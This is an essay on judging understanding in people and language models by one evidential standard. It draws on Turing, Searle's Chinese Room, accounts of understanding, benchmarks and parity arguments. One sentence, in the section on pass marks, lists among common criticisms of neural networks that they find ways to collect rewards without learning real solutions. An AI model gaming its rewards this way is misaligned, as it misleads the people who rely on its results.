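# Judging understanding and belief in people and language models by one evidential standard

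## Why the same answer is taken as understanding in a person and doubted in a model

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. It often gives answers that people would take as a sign of understanding if another person gave them. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether such answers should also be taken as a sign that the model understands.

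Suppose an examiner asks why most coasts have two high tides a day when the Earth has only one Moon. A student answers that the Moon pulls hardest on the nearest water, less on the Earth as a whole, and least on the water at the far side. The sea therefore bulges on both sides, and the turning Earth carries each coast through both bulges. A language model gives the same explanation, nearly word for word. The examiner credits the student with understanding tides but the model only with producing a correct text.

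Examiners doubt students too, because a student can learn a paragraph about tides by heart. Oral examinations exist partly to catch this. Turing (1950) remarked that examiners use them to find out whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks someone who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer answers that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, and the writer answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. A few exchanges like this would normally be enough to show that a student understands. It is unclear why anyone would still doubt the model after it had handled the same follow-up questions equally well.

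### How a language model is made

One reason for the doubt is the way models acquire their abilities. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe it, developers begin by collecting and cleaning a body of text that often runs to trillions of tokens, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure compares the prediction with the token that did come next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Over the whole text, the procedure tries to make this sum as large as possible:

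L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens on which the prediction depends, and Θ is the set of parameters. At this stage, nobody marks the explanations in the text as right or wrong, and the model does well by giving a high probability to whatever people wrote.

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which successive layers revise using the surrounding text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "bat" in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Its numbers may at first represent features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

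Further training then changes what the model does with all this. Developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. They also collect people's judgements of its answers and train it towards the answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, they automatically reward correct answers and penalise wrong ones. Many current models also take in images and sound.

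The model's training text almost certainly contained many explanations of tides, so the model may have been able to produce the right words in a way that few students could. But "it only predicts the next word" describes the first stage of training better than it describes the finished system, because later training also rewarded correct solutions, whether or not anyone had written them down before.

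### The problem of other minds

The examiner has not observed the student's understanding either. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. Each of us seems to know our own thoughts directly, but other people's only through what they say and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* sets out several answers, and they do not all have the same implications for the model.

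The oldest argument for believing in other minds is from analogy. John Stuart Mill reasoned that other people have bodies like his own and show the outward signs that in his own case come from feelings, so they probably have feelings too. The student has both the similar body and the outward signs, while the model has only the signs. Critics have long complained that the argument generalises from a single case, one's own, and many philosophers now prefer an argument from best explanation. On this view, we believe in other minds because they best explain what we observe, which is the same sort of reason physicists have for believing in electrons. This argument doesn't require a similar body, and its defenders use it to support belief in the minds of other species.

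An argument from best explanation works only if the competing explanations are worse. When philosophers discuss whether other people have minds, the competitors are far-fetched, such as God working those people as puppets. A model's answer has a more realistic competing explanation, which is that the model absorbed thousands of written explanations and reassembled one. An examiner could therefore apply the same form of inference to a student and a model and be more confident that the student understands, at least until further questions made the competing explanation less plausible.

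Some philosophers deny that we infer other people's states of mind. Fred Dretske held that we can simply see that someone is angry, provided the person would not look that way without being angry. He thought this was true for observers who know the person well, under suitable conditions. Examiners with long experience of students may be in a similar position when they listen to a student, but that does not mean they are when they read a model's output, because a sign can reliably indicate a state of mind in one population and not in another.

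### Turing's polite convention

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. Instead of constantly arguing about this, he wrote, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected that Jefferson would rather accept a test by conversation than conclude that he could be sure of no mind but his own.

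This is a good reply to a demand for certainty, since no human being could meet that demand either. It is a weaker reply to someone who does not demand certainty and extends the convention to every human being, but still asks whether the evidence for a machine is as good as the evidence that ordinarily supports the convention. Turing did not claim that the convention already covered machines. He accepted that consciousness held some mystery, but thought the question about machines could be answered before that mystery was solved.

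### The Chinese Room and the systems reply

The philosopher Searle (1980) raised a more radical doubt in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. A reader who is asked whether he ate it says no, although the story doesn't include this detail. The program could give answers of this kind, and some researchers claimed that it literally understood the stories.

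Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are a story, background information and questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. He becomes so quick, and the rules are so good, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes the reasoning. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that ran it would understand Chinese. Searle could run it without understanding Chinese, so running the program is not enough. Searle meant this to hold for any program, which would include a language model,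 since a person with enough time and paper could do its arithmetic by hand.

According to the systems reply, the whole system understands, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do every calculation in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger.

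Defenders of the systems reply did not accept this. David Cole and Ned Block argued that the result would be like two people in one head, and that the English speaker's ignorance would tell us nothing about the other person. Cole added that if someone asked Searle in Chinese how tall he was or what he had eaten for breakfast, the replies would not be about Searle's height or breakfast. Stevan Harnad, however, thinks Searle's original argument survives the systems reply.

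The defenders seem to be right that the man's failure to understand doesn't show that the system fails to understand. Presumably no single neuron in an English speaker's head understands English, although the speaker does. But Searle also complained, fairly, that the reply gives no reason to believe the system understands apart from its good answers, and whether good answers are enough was the point at issue. The systems reply removes a supposed proof that programs cannot understand, but anyone who credits a particular program with understanding still has to provide evidence.

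### What understanding is and what is evidence for it

Searle also considered what he called the other minds reply, which holds that we know only from their behaviour that other people understand, so a computer that behaves as well deserves the same credit. He dismissed it in a few lines, writing that the problem was what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. Almost every dispute about language models requires this distinction, whether or not one accepts his argument.

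Marriage illustrates the difference between constitutive and evidential conditions. Two people are married if they have entered into a valid marriage that neither death nor divorce has ended. This condition is constitutive because it is part of what being married is, so without it they are not married, whatever others believe. Wearing a wedding ring is only an evidential condition, which affects how confident an observer should be that someone is married. Many married people wear no ring, and anyone can buy one. A ring's value as evidence also depends on context. It is decent evidence that a stranger at a bus stop is married, but almost no evidence when an actor wears it as part of a costume, although the actor may well be married.

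One objection is that a model cannot understand tides because it has no body. If having a body is part of what understanding is, the examiner can stop asking questions, because no answer could make up for the lack. If a body only makes understanding more likely, as in Mill's analogy, its absence removes one ground for confidence, and other grounds may replace it. The model has also read many accounts of the tides. Like the actor's costume, this makes a polished answer weaker evidence of understanding, but it doesn't settle whether the model understands.

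Constitutive and evidential claims about understanding are easy to confuse. Searle allowed that we would rationally attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like us, "pending some reason not to", and he thought that learning it ran on a formal program would be such a reason. Read as a constitutive claim, his point is that running a program can never amount to understanding. Read as an evidential claim, it is that once we know about the program, we no longer need a mind to explain the behaviour. Someone could accept the evidential claim and reject the constitutive one. Ludwig Wittgenstein drew a related contrast between criteria and symptoms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, his interpreters still dispute whether behaviour can satisfy the criteria for a mental state when the state is absent. Accounts of understanding also differ on which conditions are constitutive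 of it.

### Parity and asymmetry arguments today

According to a parity argument, evidence that is good enough for attributing understanding to a person is good enough for a model too. According to an asymmetry argument, some difference between people and models makes the same evidence weaker for a model, or makes it no evidence at all.

The computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2026) defends a version of the first in *Has AI Succeeded?* He argues that we judge whether people are intelligent by what they say and do, not by how their neurons fire, and that we should judge language models the same way. He leaves open whether today's models are intelligent, and cares more about what happens when people treat them as if they were. He counts Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) among those who do infer signs of intelligence or thinking from the models' performance. Keller and Eisenmann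 conclude only that it is premature to rule out understanding.

Arguments for treating people and models differently can be constitutive, about what understanding is, or evidential, about what shows it. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, report a constitutive argument that a model can use the word "tickle" correctly but doesn't understand it, because understanding the word means connecting it with a sensation the model has never felt. This argument is much weaker for tides, which a student may well understand without having felt the Moon's pull. David Leslie, whom Keller and Eisenmann quote as an opponent, argues more broadly that models combine strings of symbols according to how likely they are to occur together, and therefore lack semantics altogether. Keller and Eisenmann answer that a simple training objective does not imply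 simple processing. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Their answer shows that we can't infer a lack of semantics from the training objective alone, but showing that a model does process meanings would require examining the model.

Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the evidential form with BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. One item argues that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life, and asks whether the statement that fits the argument is that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the correct choice. When they altered the items to remove these clues, BERT's performance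 fell to roughly the level of guessing. A person with BERT's original score would very probably have followed the arguments, so the same test can be good evidence of understanding in people but poor evidence of it in a model. BERT was small by current standards, and its failure does not show that later models fail in the same way.

Follow-up questions may have a similar weakness. Rapaport cites Sasha Luccioni and Gary Marcus, who argued in 2023 that it is silly to question models about themselves because models do not know the answers and only generate different strings of words on different occasions. He also points out that some patients with surgically divided brains invent reasons for their own odd behaviour, so the problem is not limited to machines.

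Until a few years ago, according to Mitchell and Krakauer, AI researchers generally agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed. But in 2022, active researchers in natural-language processing were surveyed on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question is now dated, because many leading models no longer learn from text alone. It was also about what is possible in principle, so a researcher could have agreed and still have refused, like the examiner, to credit any model then in existence with understanding the tides.

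## Stating what is said to be understood, and by what

The researchers who split almost evenly in the 2022 survey may have disagreed less than their answers suggest, because the question left each of them to decide what counts as understanding language. One may have been thinking of grammar and another of noticing when a friend is joking. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for making claims about understanding precise, without defending any single view of what understanding is. It treats every claim as having the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is the target, the thing it understands.

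The procedure has five steps. The assessor first states exactly which system the claim is about, then what the target is, and then which account of understanding the claim relies on, including any requirement about the system's history or experience. The fourth step is to compare the claim with the evidence. If the evidence is narrower than the claim, the assessor may have to go back and choose a narrower system or target. The assessor gives a verdict only after completing these steps.

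### Which system

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which people talk about AI systems, and they give each level a human counterpart.

| Level | Question about a machine | Question about people |
|---|---|---|
| Base system: a general technique, before anyone trains a particular model with it | Do language models understand language? | Do human beings, as a species, understand language? |
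| Trained system: a particular model after training | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do graduates of a certain language school understand English? |
| Embedded system: a trained system with resources it can use as it works | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it to reason step by step? | Do graduates of a certain institute understand first-order logic when they have pencil and paper? |
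| Distributed system: several systems and resources taken as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the person prompting it, together, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

The survey question was about a base system. BERT's accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed the verbal clues, but BERT was a single trained system, so its failure is weak evidence about language models as a class.

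A fair comparison gives the model and the person the same aids. A model that answers without outside help should be compared with a person who answers from memory. If the model can use a calculator or search the internet, the person should be able to do so too. Scratch paper is harder to match, because many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them roughly as scratch paper helps a person. Such a model has an advantage over a student who must answer at once.

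In the same set-up, we can sometimes attribute understanding either to an individual or to a larger system. When someone leads GPT-4 through a logic problem step by step, we can say that GPT-4 understands the problem with help, or that only the pair understands it. The same choice arises when a teacher asks a pupil leading questions. The systems reply to Searle involves a similar choice, between the man in the room and the whole system. If a commercial service sends different questions to different models under one name, an outside tester can make claims only about the service.

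### What the system is supposed to understand

"Understanding the tides" could mean being able to explain why most coasts have two high tides a day or to predict when the water will be highest at Dover next Tuesday. A person can do one well and the other very badly.

If researchers leave the target vague, they can easily change it later. According to *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024), chess served for nearly 50 years as a stand-in for machine understanding before AI researchers abandoned it for harder tests. Such a change can be reasonable, because discovering that a machine can win by searching enormous numbers of positions shows that chess was a worse test than it seemed. But if nobody said in advance what winning at chess was supposed to show, it is hard to tell a reasonable change from a refusal to accept the result.

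### Internal models and abilities

Chen and colleagues sort views of understanding into two families. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how the parts of the thing understood depend on one another. ("Model" here means this internal representation, not a language model.) On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what the system can do.

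They compare the two using a pair of imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of observed times and distances, and it returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION calculates the distance from a formula based on Newton's laws:

d = ½ g t²

Here d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. The formula gives 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 metres after two. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION can do worse because its formula ignores air resistance, while LOOK-UP's observations include its effects.

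On a model-based account, EQUATION understands falling objects better than LOOK-UP despite its lower score, because it contains the relationship between time and distance (doubling the time quadruples the distance), while LOOK-UP contains only a list of pairs. The scores are at best indirect evidence of what either program contains.

On an ability-based account, which system understands more depends on which ability matters. If it is doing well on this test, LOOK-UP understands more, since it scored 83% and EQUATION scored 76%. But most people who test for understanding want to know how a system handles new cases. Suppose the table has entries only for whole seconds. For 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has nothing to return. Since LOOK-UP scored 83%, at least 83% of the questions must have been about times in its table. If half of them had been about other times, it could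 have scored at most 50%.

The best reason for a model-based account is that it explains what is wrong with memorised answers even when they are all correct. Ned Block imagined a system that mimics intelligence using only look-up tables. If the tables covered every question a tester would ever ask, no test would expose the system, but many people would still deny that it understood anything. A defender of the ability-based account has to either accept that the system understands or say that the ability must extend to questions nobody will ask.

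The best objection to a model-based account is that the right internal structure might have no effect on what a system does. If a brain scan showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but they kept misapplying it, we would be reluctant to say that they understood it. This case favours the ability-based account. The two accounts can also be combined by requiring an internal representation that guides the system's answers. That would exclude both Block's tables and the person who misapplies Newton's law, but a tester would then have to look inside the system as well as question it.

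EQUATION's lower score also raises the question of whether understanding has to be accurate, since its formula is not strictly true of anything that falls through air. Some philosophers think that simplifications that are not strictly true, such as a frictionless plane, can help us understand things. Others reply that when simplifications help, their false parts are not the reason. The usual explanation of the tides is also a simplification, because continents get in the way of the two bulges of water, so an examiner who required strict truth would have to fail both the student and the model.

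### Does history or experience matter as well?

Either account can include further requirements, such as that the system acquired its representations or abilities in the right way, through some connection with the target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex from many conversations. The therapist has never met a second patient, Alex B., who is so similar to Alex that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If we want to say that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., the difference can only be in its history.

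The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a case that counts against this requirement. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines someone who reads a history book full of false statements about the Comanche but, because of dyslexia, happens to misread each one as a true statement. Kvanvig thinks the reader could come to understand the subject this way. Duncan Pritchard disagrees, because he thinks understanding has to come from a reliable source or method.

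A requirement about history does not by itself distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION. If someone measured the falls recorded in LOOK-UP's table, the program has a direct connection with real objects falling through air, so it might count as understanding how those objects fell, though hardly as understanding gravity. The example does not specify where EQUATION came from, but its formula is good evidence that real measurements shaped it at some point. If a random process had produced the same formula, EQUATION would still have scored 76% but would have failed the requirement. On some theories, history also helps determine what a word or an internal state is about.

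Another possible requirement is subjective experience. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not had the experience, not that she has the meaning of the word wrong. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) quotes the physicist Roger Penrose's much broader claim that, in normal usage, understanding of any kind "requires some 'awareness'". Assuming that neither LOOK-UP nor EQUATION has any experience, both would fail Penrose's requirement whatever their scores.

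Some philosophers support a broad requirement by appealing to imagination. Someone who has read that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth does seem to gain something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. But they may be gaining an ability, such as judging roughly how many Earths would fit across the Sun, and then the experience would be a way of acquiring understanding rather than part of it. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about love. Perhaps only someone who has felt love can form the right representation of it, but the understanding could still consist in the representation.

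The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, people often think they understand how a helicopter takes off, or how pedals move a bicycle, when they do not. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, though that leaves open whether understanding requires some other kind of experience.

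Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that understanding does not require consciousness. They separate meaning, which they regard as a structure of relations, from conscious access to it. One of their examples is the mathematical concept of a group. When Évariste Galois introduced it, it had many properties that mathematicians had yet to discover. The example shows that a structure can contain more than anyone is conscious of, but not that anything can grasp the structure without being conscious, which Penrose denies.

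Anyone who claims that experience is needed to understand the tides, and not only to understand love or grief, should say which experience a student needs, because examiners have never checked for one.

### Explaining why, and asking what if

Philosophers who study knowledge have mostly had people in mind, but their criteria are easy to turn into questions for a model. In one of Pritchard's examples, someone learns from a reliable source that the Moon's gravity causes the tides. This person knows why the tides rise and fall, but Pritchard would expect them to keep asking questions until they grasped how the cause produces the effect.

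Alison Hills calls the ability that understanding adds to belief "cognitive control". In her example, a person might accept on someone else's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. To understand why it is right, the person must also be able to use the connection between the two claims to draw further conclusions, such as whether the same reason supports a gift to a wealthy university.

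Sullivan (2018) says in *Understanding: not know-how* that epistemologists largely agree that understanding why something is so partly consists in abilities such as constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions. She argues that these are the kind of abilities we use in knowing ordinary facts, not practical skills. This makes it easier to regard understanding as a kind of knowledge. Philosophers usually take knowledge to require belief, so on that view a model might need beliefs to understand anything. Chen and colleagues suggest extending such accounts to cover representations that are not beliefs.

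James Woodward's criterion is probably the easiest to test. He thinks grasping how things are connected means being able to answer "what if things had been different?" questions, which includes knowing which changes would make no difference. If the Earth turned twice as fast, high tides would come about twice as often. If the Moon were twice as far away, the tides it raised would be only about an eighth as high, but there would still be two a day.

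EQUATION can answer some questions of this kind. For a fall lasting twice as long, it would give four times the distance. But its only input is time, so it can't calculate how far the object would have fallen on the Moon, where g is about a sixth as large. By Woodward's criterion, EQUATION has some understanding of how distance depends on time near the Earth's surface, but none of how distance depends on gravity.

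### One test for people and machines

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron, de Regt and colleagues (2024) propose using criteria like these to test people, AI systems and people who work with AI systems. They adopt an ability-based account and propose that how well someone or something understands a phenomenon depends on how complete its information is, how well it can explain the phenomenon, and how many correct inferences it can make about changed circumstances. Like Rapaport, they appeal to how we judge people, and they see no clear reason why different mechanisms could not produce understanding.

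Barman and colleagues suggest a type of question for each. What-questions ask for facts, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions ask for explanations, such as why both hedgehogs and bears hibernate. What-if questions ask about changes. One of their examples is a weight bouncing on a spring. The time for one complete bounce is 2π√(m/k), where m is the mass and k is the stiffness of the spring. Making the spring four times as stiff would therefore halve the time. They would also ask what would happen if the spring broke. A good answer depends on recognising that the formula would no longer apply.

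Experts in each field would write the questions, limit online access to the answers and give some questions more weight than others. The weights could change the result considerably. For example, LOOK-UP might do very well on questions about recorded distances but score nothing on questions that ask for explanations, so a test that mainly rewarded facts would rank it highly.

Barman and colleagues report no results, and one part of their plan would make people and models hard to compare. They suggest that people could take multiple-choice tests, while language models would need something like a chat. With four options, a person who knows nothing will guess about a quarter of the answers correctly, but will rarely guess a correct explanation. The same score would be stronger evidence of understanding for the model than for the person. Giving both the same questions in the same form would remove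 this problem.

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) proposed a test based on teaching. A teacher, who may be a machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a human referee then questions both. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the teacher counts as having scientific understanding. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher may have a poor student, and that a teacher and student who are equally wrong would be hard to tell apart. They would test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions each time, and test the teacher separately.

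A test given only to models cannot show whether they fall short of people. Wang, Du and colleagues (*The Illusion of What If*, 2026) gave six models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Another language model marked the answers, checking whether they supported each causal step and met a list of requirements for the question. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 out of 100. Wang and colleagues suggest that fluent answers often hide weak causal reasoning, and they found many gaps in the weaker answers. But they report no scores for people, and a well-informed person would probably lose marks on the smartphone question too.

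### Making a vague claim testable

Chen and colleagues discuss GPT-4, an older model that scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. Law graduates who score this well tend to have relevant experience and be able to handle new cases. GPT-4 has no experience of legal practice, and its score may not reflect the same ability. The result supports the claim that GPT-4 can answer bar exam questions, but showing that it understands the law would take further evidence.

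"AI understands the tides" is even harder to assess. It does not name a system, and a defender can always point to another model or another sense of "understands". The system could instead be one dated version of a language model, with no internet access or calculator but with room to write out its reasoning. The people for comparison could be first-year physics students with pencil and paper and no notes. The target could be the usual simplified explanation of why the Moon causes two high tides a day. If the claim relies on an ability-based account, with no requirement about history or experience, it could become:

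> When allowed to work in writing but given no other help, this model or student can say how the Moon's tides would differ after at least eight of ten changes to the Earth or the Moon, and can correctly explain each answer. The examiner wrote the ten questions for this test.

Eight out of ten is a matter of judgement, but the examiner must choose it before seeing any answers. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience could accept the result and still deny that the model understands the tides, but the disagreement would then clearly be about what understanding requires.

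Some of the changes should make no difference, such as giving the Moon a smaller radius but the same mass. Another question could add a second, identical Moon at the same distance on the opposite side of the Earth. Someone who has learned only that the Moon pulls the water towards it may answer that the two pulls cancel and the tides disappear. Someone who can use the full explanation will work out that each Moon raises a bulge on both sides of the Earth, so the tides would be about twice as high.

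## What using one standard requires

Suppose a student and a language model each correctly answer eight of the examiner's ten questions about altered tides. The examiner passes the student but wants more evidence before passing the model, and the model's defenders complain of a double standard. Their objection could be to the definition of understanding, the test, the pass mark or the rule for weighing evidence. An examiner can vary some of these between candidates while keeping others the same, and fairness does not require all four to be the same.

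### Definition, test, pass mark and rule

Fairness requires using the same definition for people and models. If "understands the tides" meant one thing for students and another for models, the examiner would be answering a different question about each. The definition can be as demanding as the examiner likes, as long as it also applies to people.

Some researchers hold that models cannot, by definition, understand language, a view that Trott calls "axiomatic rejection" in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* Trott points out that if a model does well on a comprehension test, someone with this view has to conclude that the test is bad, and psychologists may then have to stop using it on people. This doesn't quite follow, because a test can work well for people and badly for models, as BERT's score on the argument test showed. But anyone who says this about a test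 should be able to explain what lets the model pass without understanding, and why it doesn't help people in the same way.

On the opposite view, which Trott calls the "duck test", something that behaves as if it understands probably does. Supporters of this view have to say how many tests are enough and then accept the result. When Trott wrote, GPT-3 was approaching human performance on a task about other people's false beliefs, so supporters might soon have had to accept that it had beliefs about beliefs. Trott leans towards the duck test anyway, because it at least lets evidence settle the question.

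People and language models can be given different tests and still be judged by the same standard. An optician may test an adult's eyesight with letters and a small child's with pictures, and still measure the same thing. Using letters for both would fail every child who could not yet read. French, in *Peeking behind the screen*, makes a similar criticism of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a typed conversation. He compares it to a "Rock Test" of strength that uses a rock weighing 25 tonnes. Anyone who passed would be strong, but nobody would pass, so the test could not tell strong people from weak ones. French thinks that if the judges asked rigorous enough questions, only something that had a human body and had lived a human life could pass. A machine could then fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

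"Pass mark" can mean either the level of understanding that counts as enough or the score that shows it. The level should be the same for everyone, but the score may differ. It should be higher on a multiple-choice test, for example, than on a written one.

People often demand too high a level of performance from machines. Keller and Eisenmann criticise researchers who conclude that models cannot think because they fail on larger versions of logic puzzles, or that they cannot understand other people's thoughts because they fail on altered versions of a standard task. A significant gap between models and people would show that models lacked a capacity only if the capacity were all-or-nothing. People also differ from one another in these capacities, and nobody concludes that the less able half lack them entirely.

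The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls one form of this mistake "anthropofabulation", which means scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* adds that researchers examine the scores of artificial systems very sceptically, but rarely ask how the human performance used for comparison was chosen and scored. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner finds the same bias in four common criticisms of neural networks: that they need too much data, break easily, are inscrutable, and find ways to collect rewards without learning real solutions. A fair level of performance is one that people we already credit with understanding actually reach. If students pass with eight correct answers out of ten and an occasional muddle, the examiner can't demand ten from the model on the grounds that anyone who really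 understands makes no mistakes.

The examiner must also use the same rule to decide how far a result should change their confidence that a candidate understands. Suppose two candidates give the same answers, were equally likely to understand beforehand, and were equally likely to give those answers without understanding. The examiner then has no reason to believe that one understands and doubt that the other does. If either of those probabilities differs between the candidates, the same rule will give different verdicts.

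### The parity argument

Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, gives a particularly clear version of the parity argument. He thought Turing's point had nothing to do with fooling judges at a party game, and he restated it with a pen-pal:

1. If we had exchanged letters with someone for a lifetime, we would infer that this person had a mind, without ever having seen them.
2. In drawing this conclusion, we would not rely on the person's appearance or on any facts about biology.
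3. A machine could, in principle, write letters that we could not tell from a person's for just as long.
4. It is arbitrary to ask more of a machine than of a person just because it is a machine, especially when nobody yet knows what either really is.
5. We should therefore infer that this machine has a mind too.

The lifetime of letters matters because it rules out tricks that work for five minutes. Harnad also thought that letters were too narrow a test, because writing them is only a small part of what people can do. A machine that could only exchange text couldn't tell you the colour of a flower you had enclosed with its birthday letter. Many current models could answer from a photograph, but Harnad preferred a test that also covered everything people do with objects in the world.

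The second step is the weakest. Someone who has never seen their pen-pal still assumes a human is writing, because until recently only a human could have written the letters. Facts about biology may therefore have always supported the inference, even though no one needed to mention them. If so, learning that a machine wrote the letters removes part of the original evidence, and it isn't arbitrary to ask for other evidence to replace it.

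A more recent version of the argument uses actual results. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature*, conclude that current language models have general intelligence. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People have general intelligence, and we infer this from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
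2. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking or abilities beyond those of any person.
3. The best language models converse as well as people do and perform at expert level in several fields.
4. When we find this much evidence in a person, general intelligence is the best explanation of it.
5. We should not ask more of a machine, so these models have general intelligence too.

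They sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, where they can point to a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next is expert performance, such as winning an olympiad gold medal or solving PhD-level problems in more than one subject. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve, so a model does not need it to count as generally intelligent. In February 2026, they judged that the best models had reached the lower two tiers. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence".

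General intelligence is different from understanding, since a generally intelligent system could misunderstand the tides, as many people do. But inferring that a system has general intelligence takes the same form as inferring that it understands something, and most of the objections are the same.

### Replies to the Nature argument

Some critics think the *Nature* piece changes its definition of general intelligence partway through. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that it starts by describing general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, but later dismisses a requirement for a body as bias towards humans. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, a system without a body falls short of the original description. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself, because human-level intelligence is a tangle of related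 abilities and the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* examines the similar assumption that we can rank all intelligences along a single line with humans as the benchmark. These objections are good reasons to make narrower claims, such as a claim about ten questions on the tides, against which they have much less force.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also say that the argument weakens the definition, but most of their reply is about the evidence. They take general intelligence to include coping reliably with new situations. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are poor evidence of this, especially when developers train models on the tests or very similar material. Some of their claims about what models cannot do describe the systems of early 2026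 and quickly became outdated, but the point about benchmarks does not depend on those claims.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without people, and the birds could then sort pictures they had never seen. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, this did not show that the birds could reason flexibly outside the task. But the pigeons had learned something that carried over to new pictures, so the experiment is a reason to draw a narrow conclusion from a success, rather than no conclusion.

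In a second example, researchers asked six language models and a group of non-experts to judge how reliable various news sources were. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the people often held back when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models gave confident verdicts even when warned of the uncertainty. The neurobiologist Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, reports that the models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time and that the people did no better than chance. He objects that the study nevertheless described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge and the people's failure as a different method.

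Both criticisms can be right, because they concern different abilities. The models did much better than the people at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, but their misplaced confidence counts against them if the assessment is about adjusting confidence to the evidence. An assessor can choose either ability but then has to assess both groups on it. Marking the models down for misplaced confidence while excusing the people's inaccuracy would be a double standard.

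In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box in this comparison. Nobody fully understands how it works, and we have no alternative to understanding as an explanation of what people do. But engineers designed language models and know their operating principle, predicting tokens by statistical optimisation. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain a model's behaviour without mentioning understanding. To establish general intelligence, someone would have to show that the known mechanism could not fully account for what the system does.

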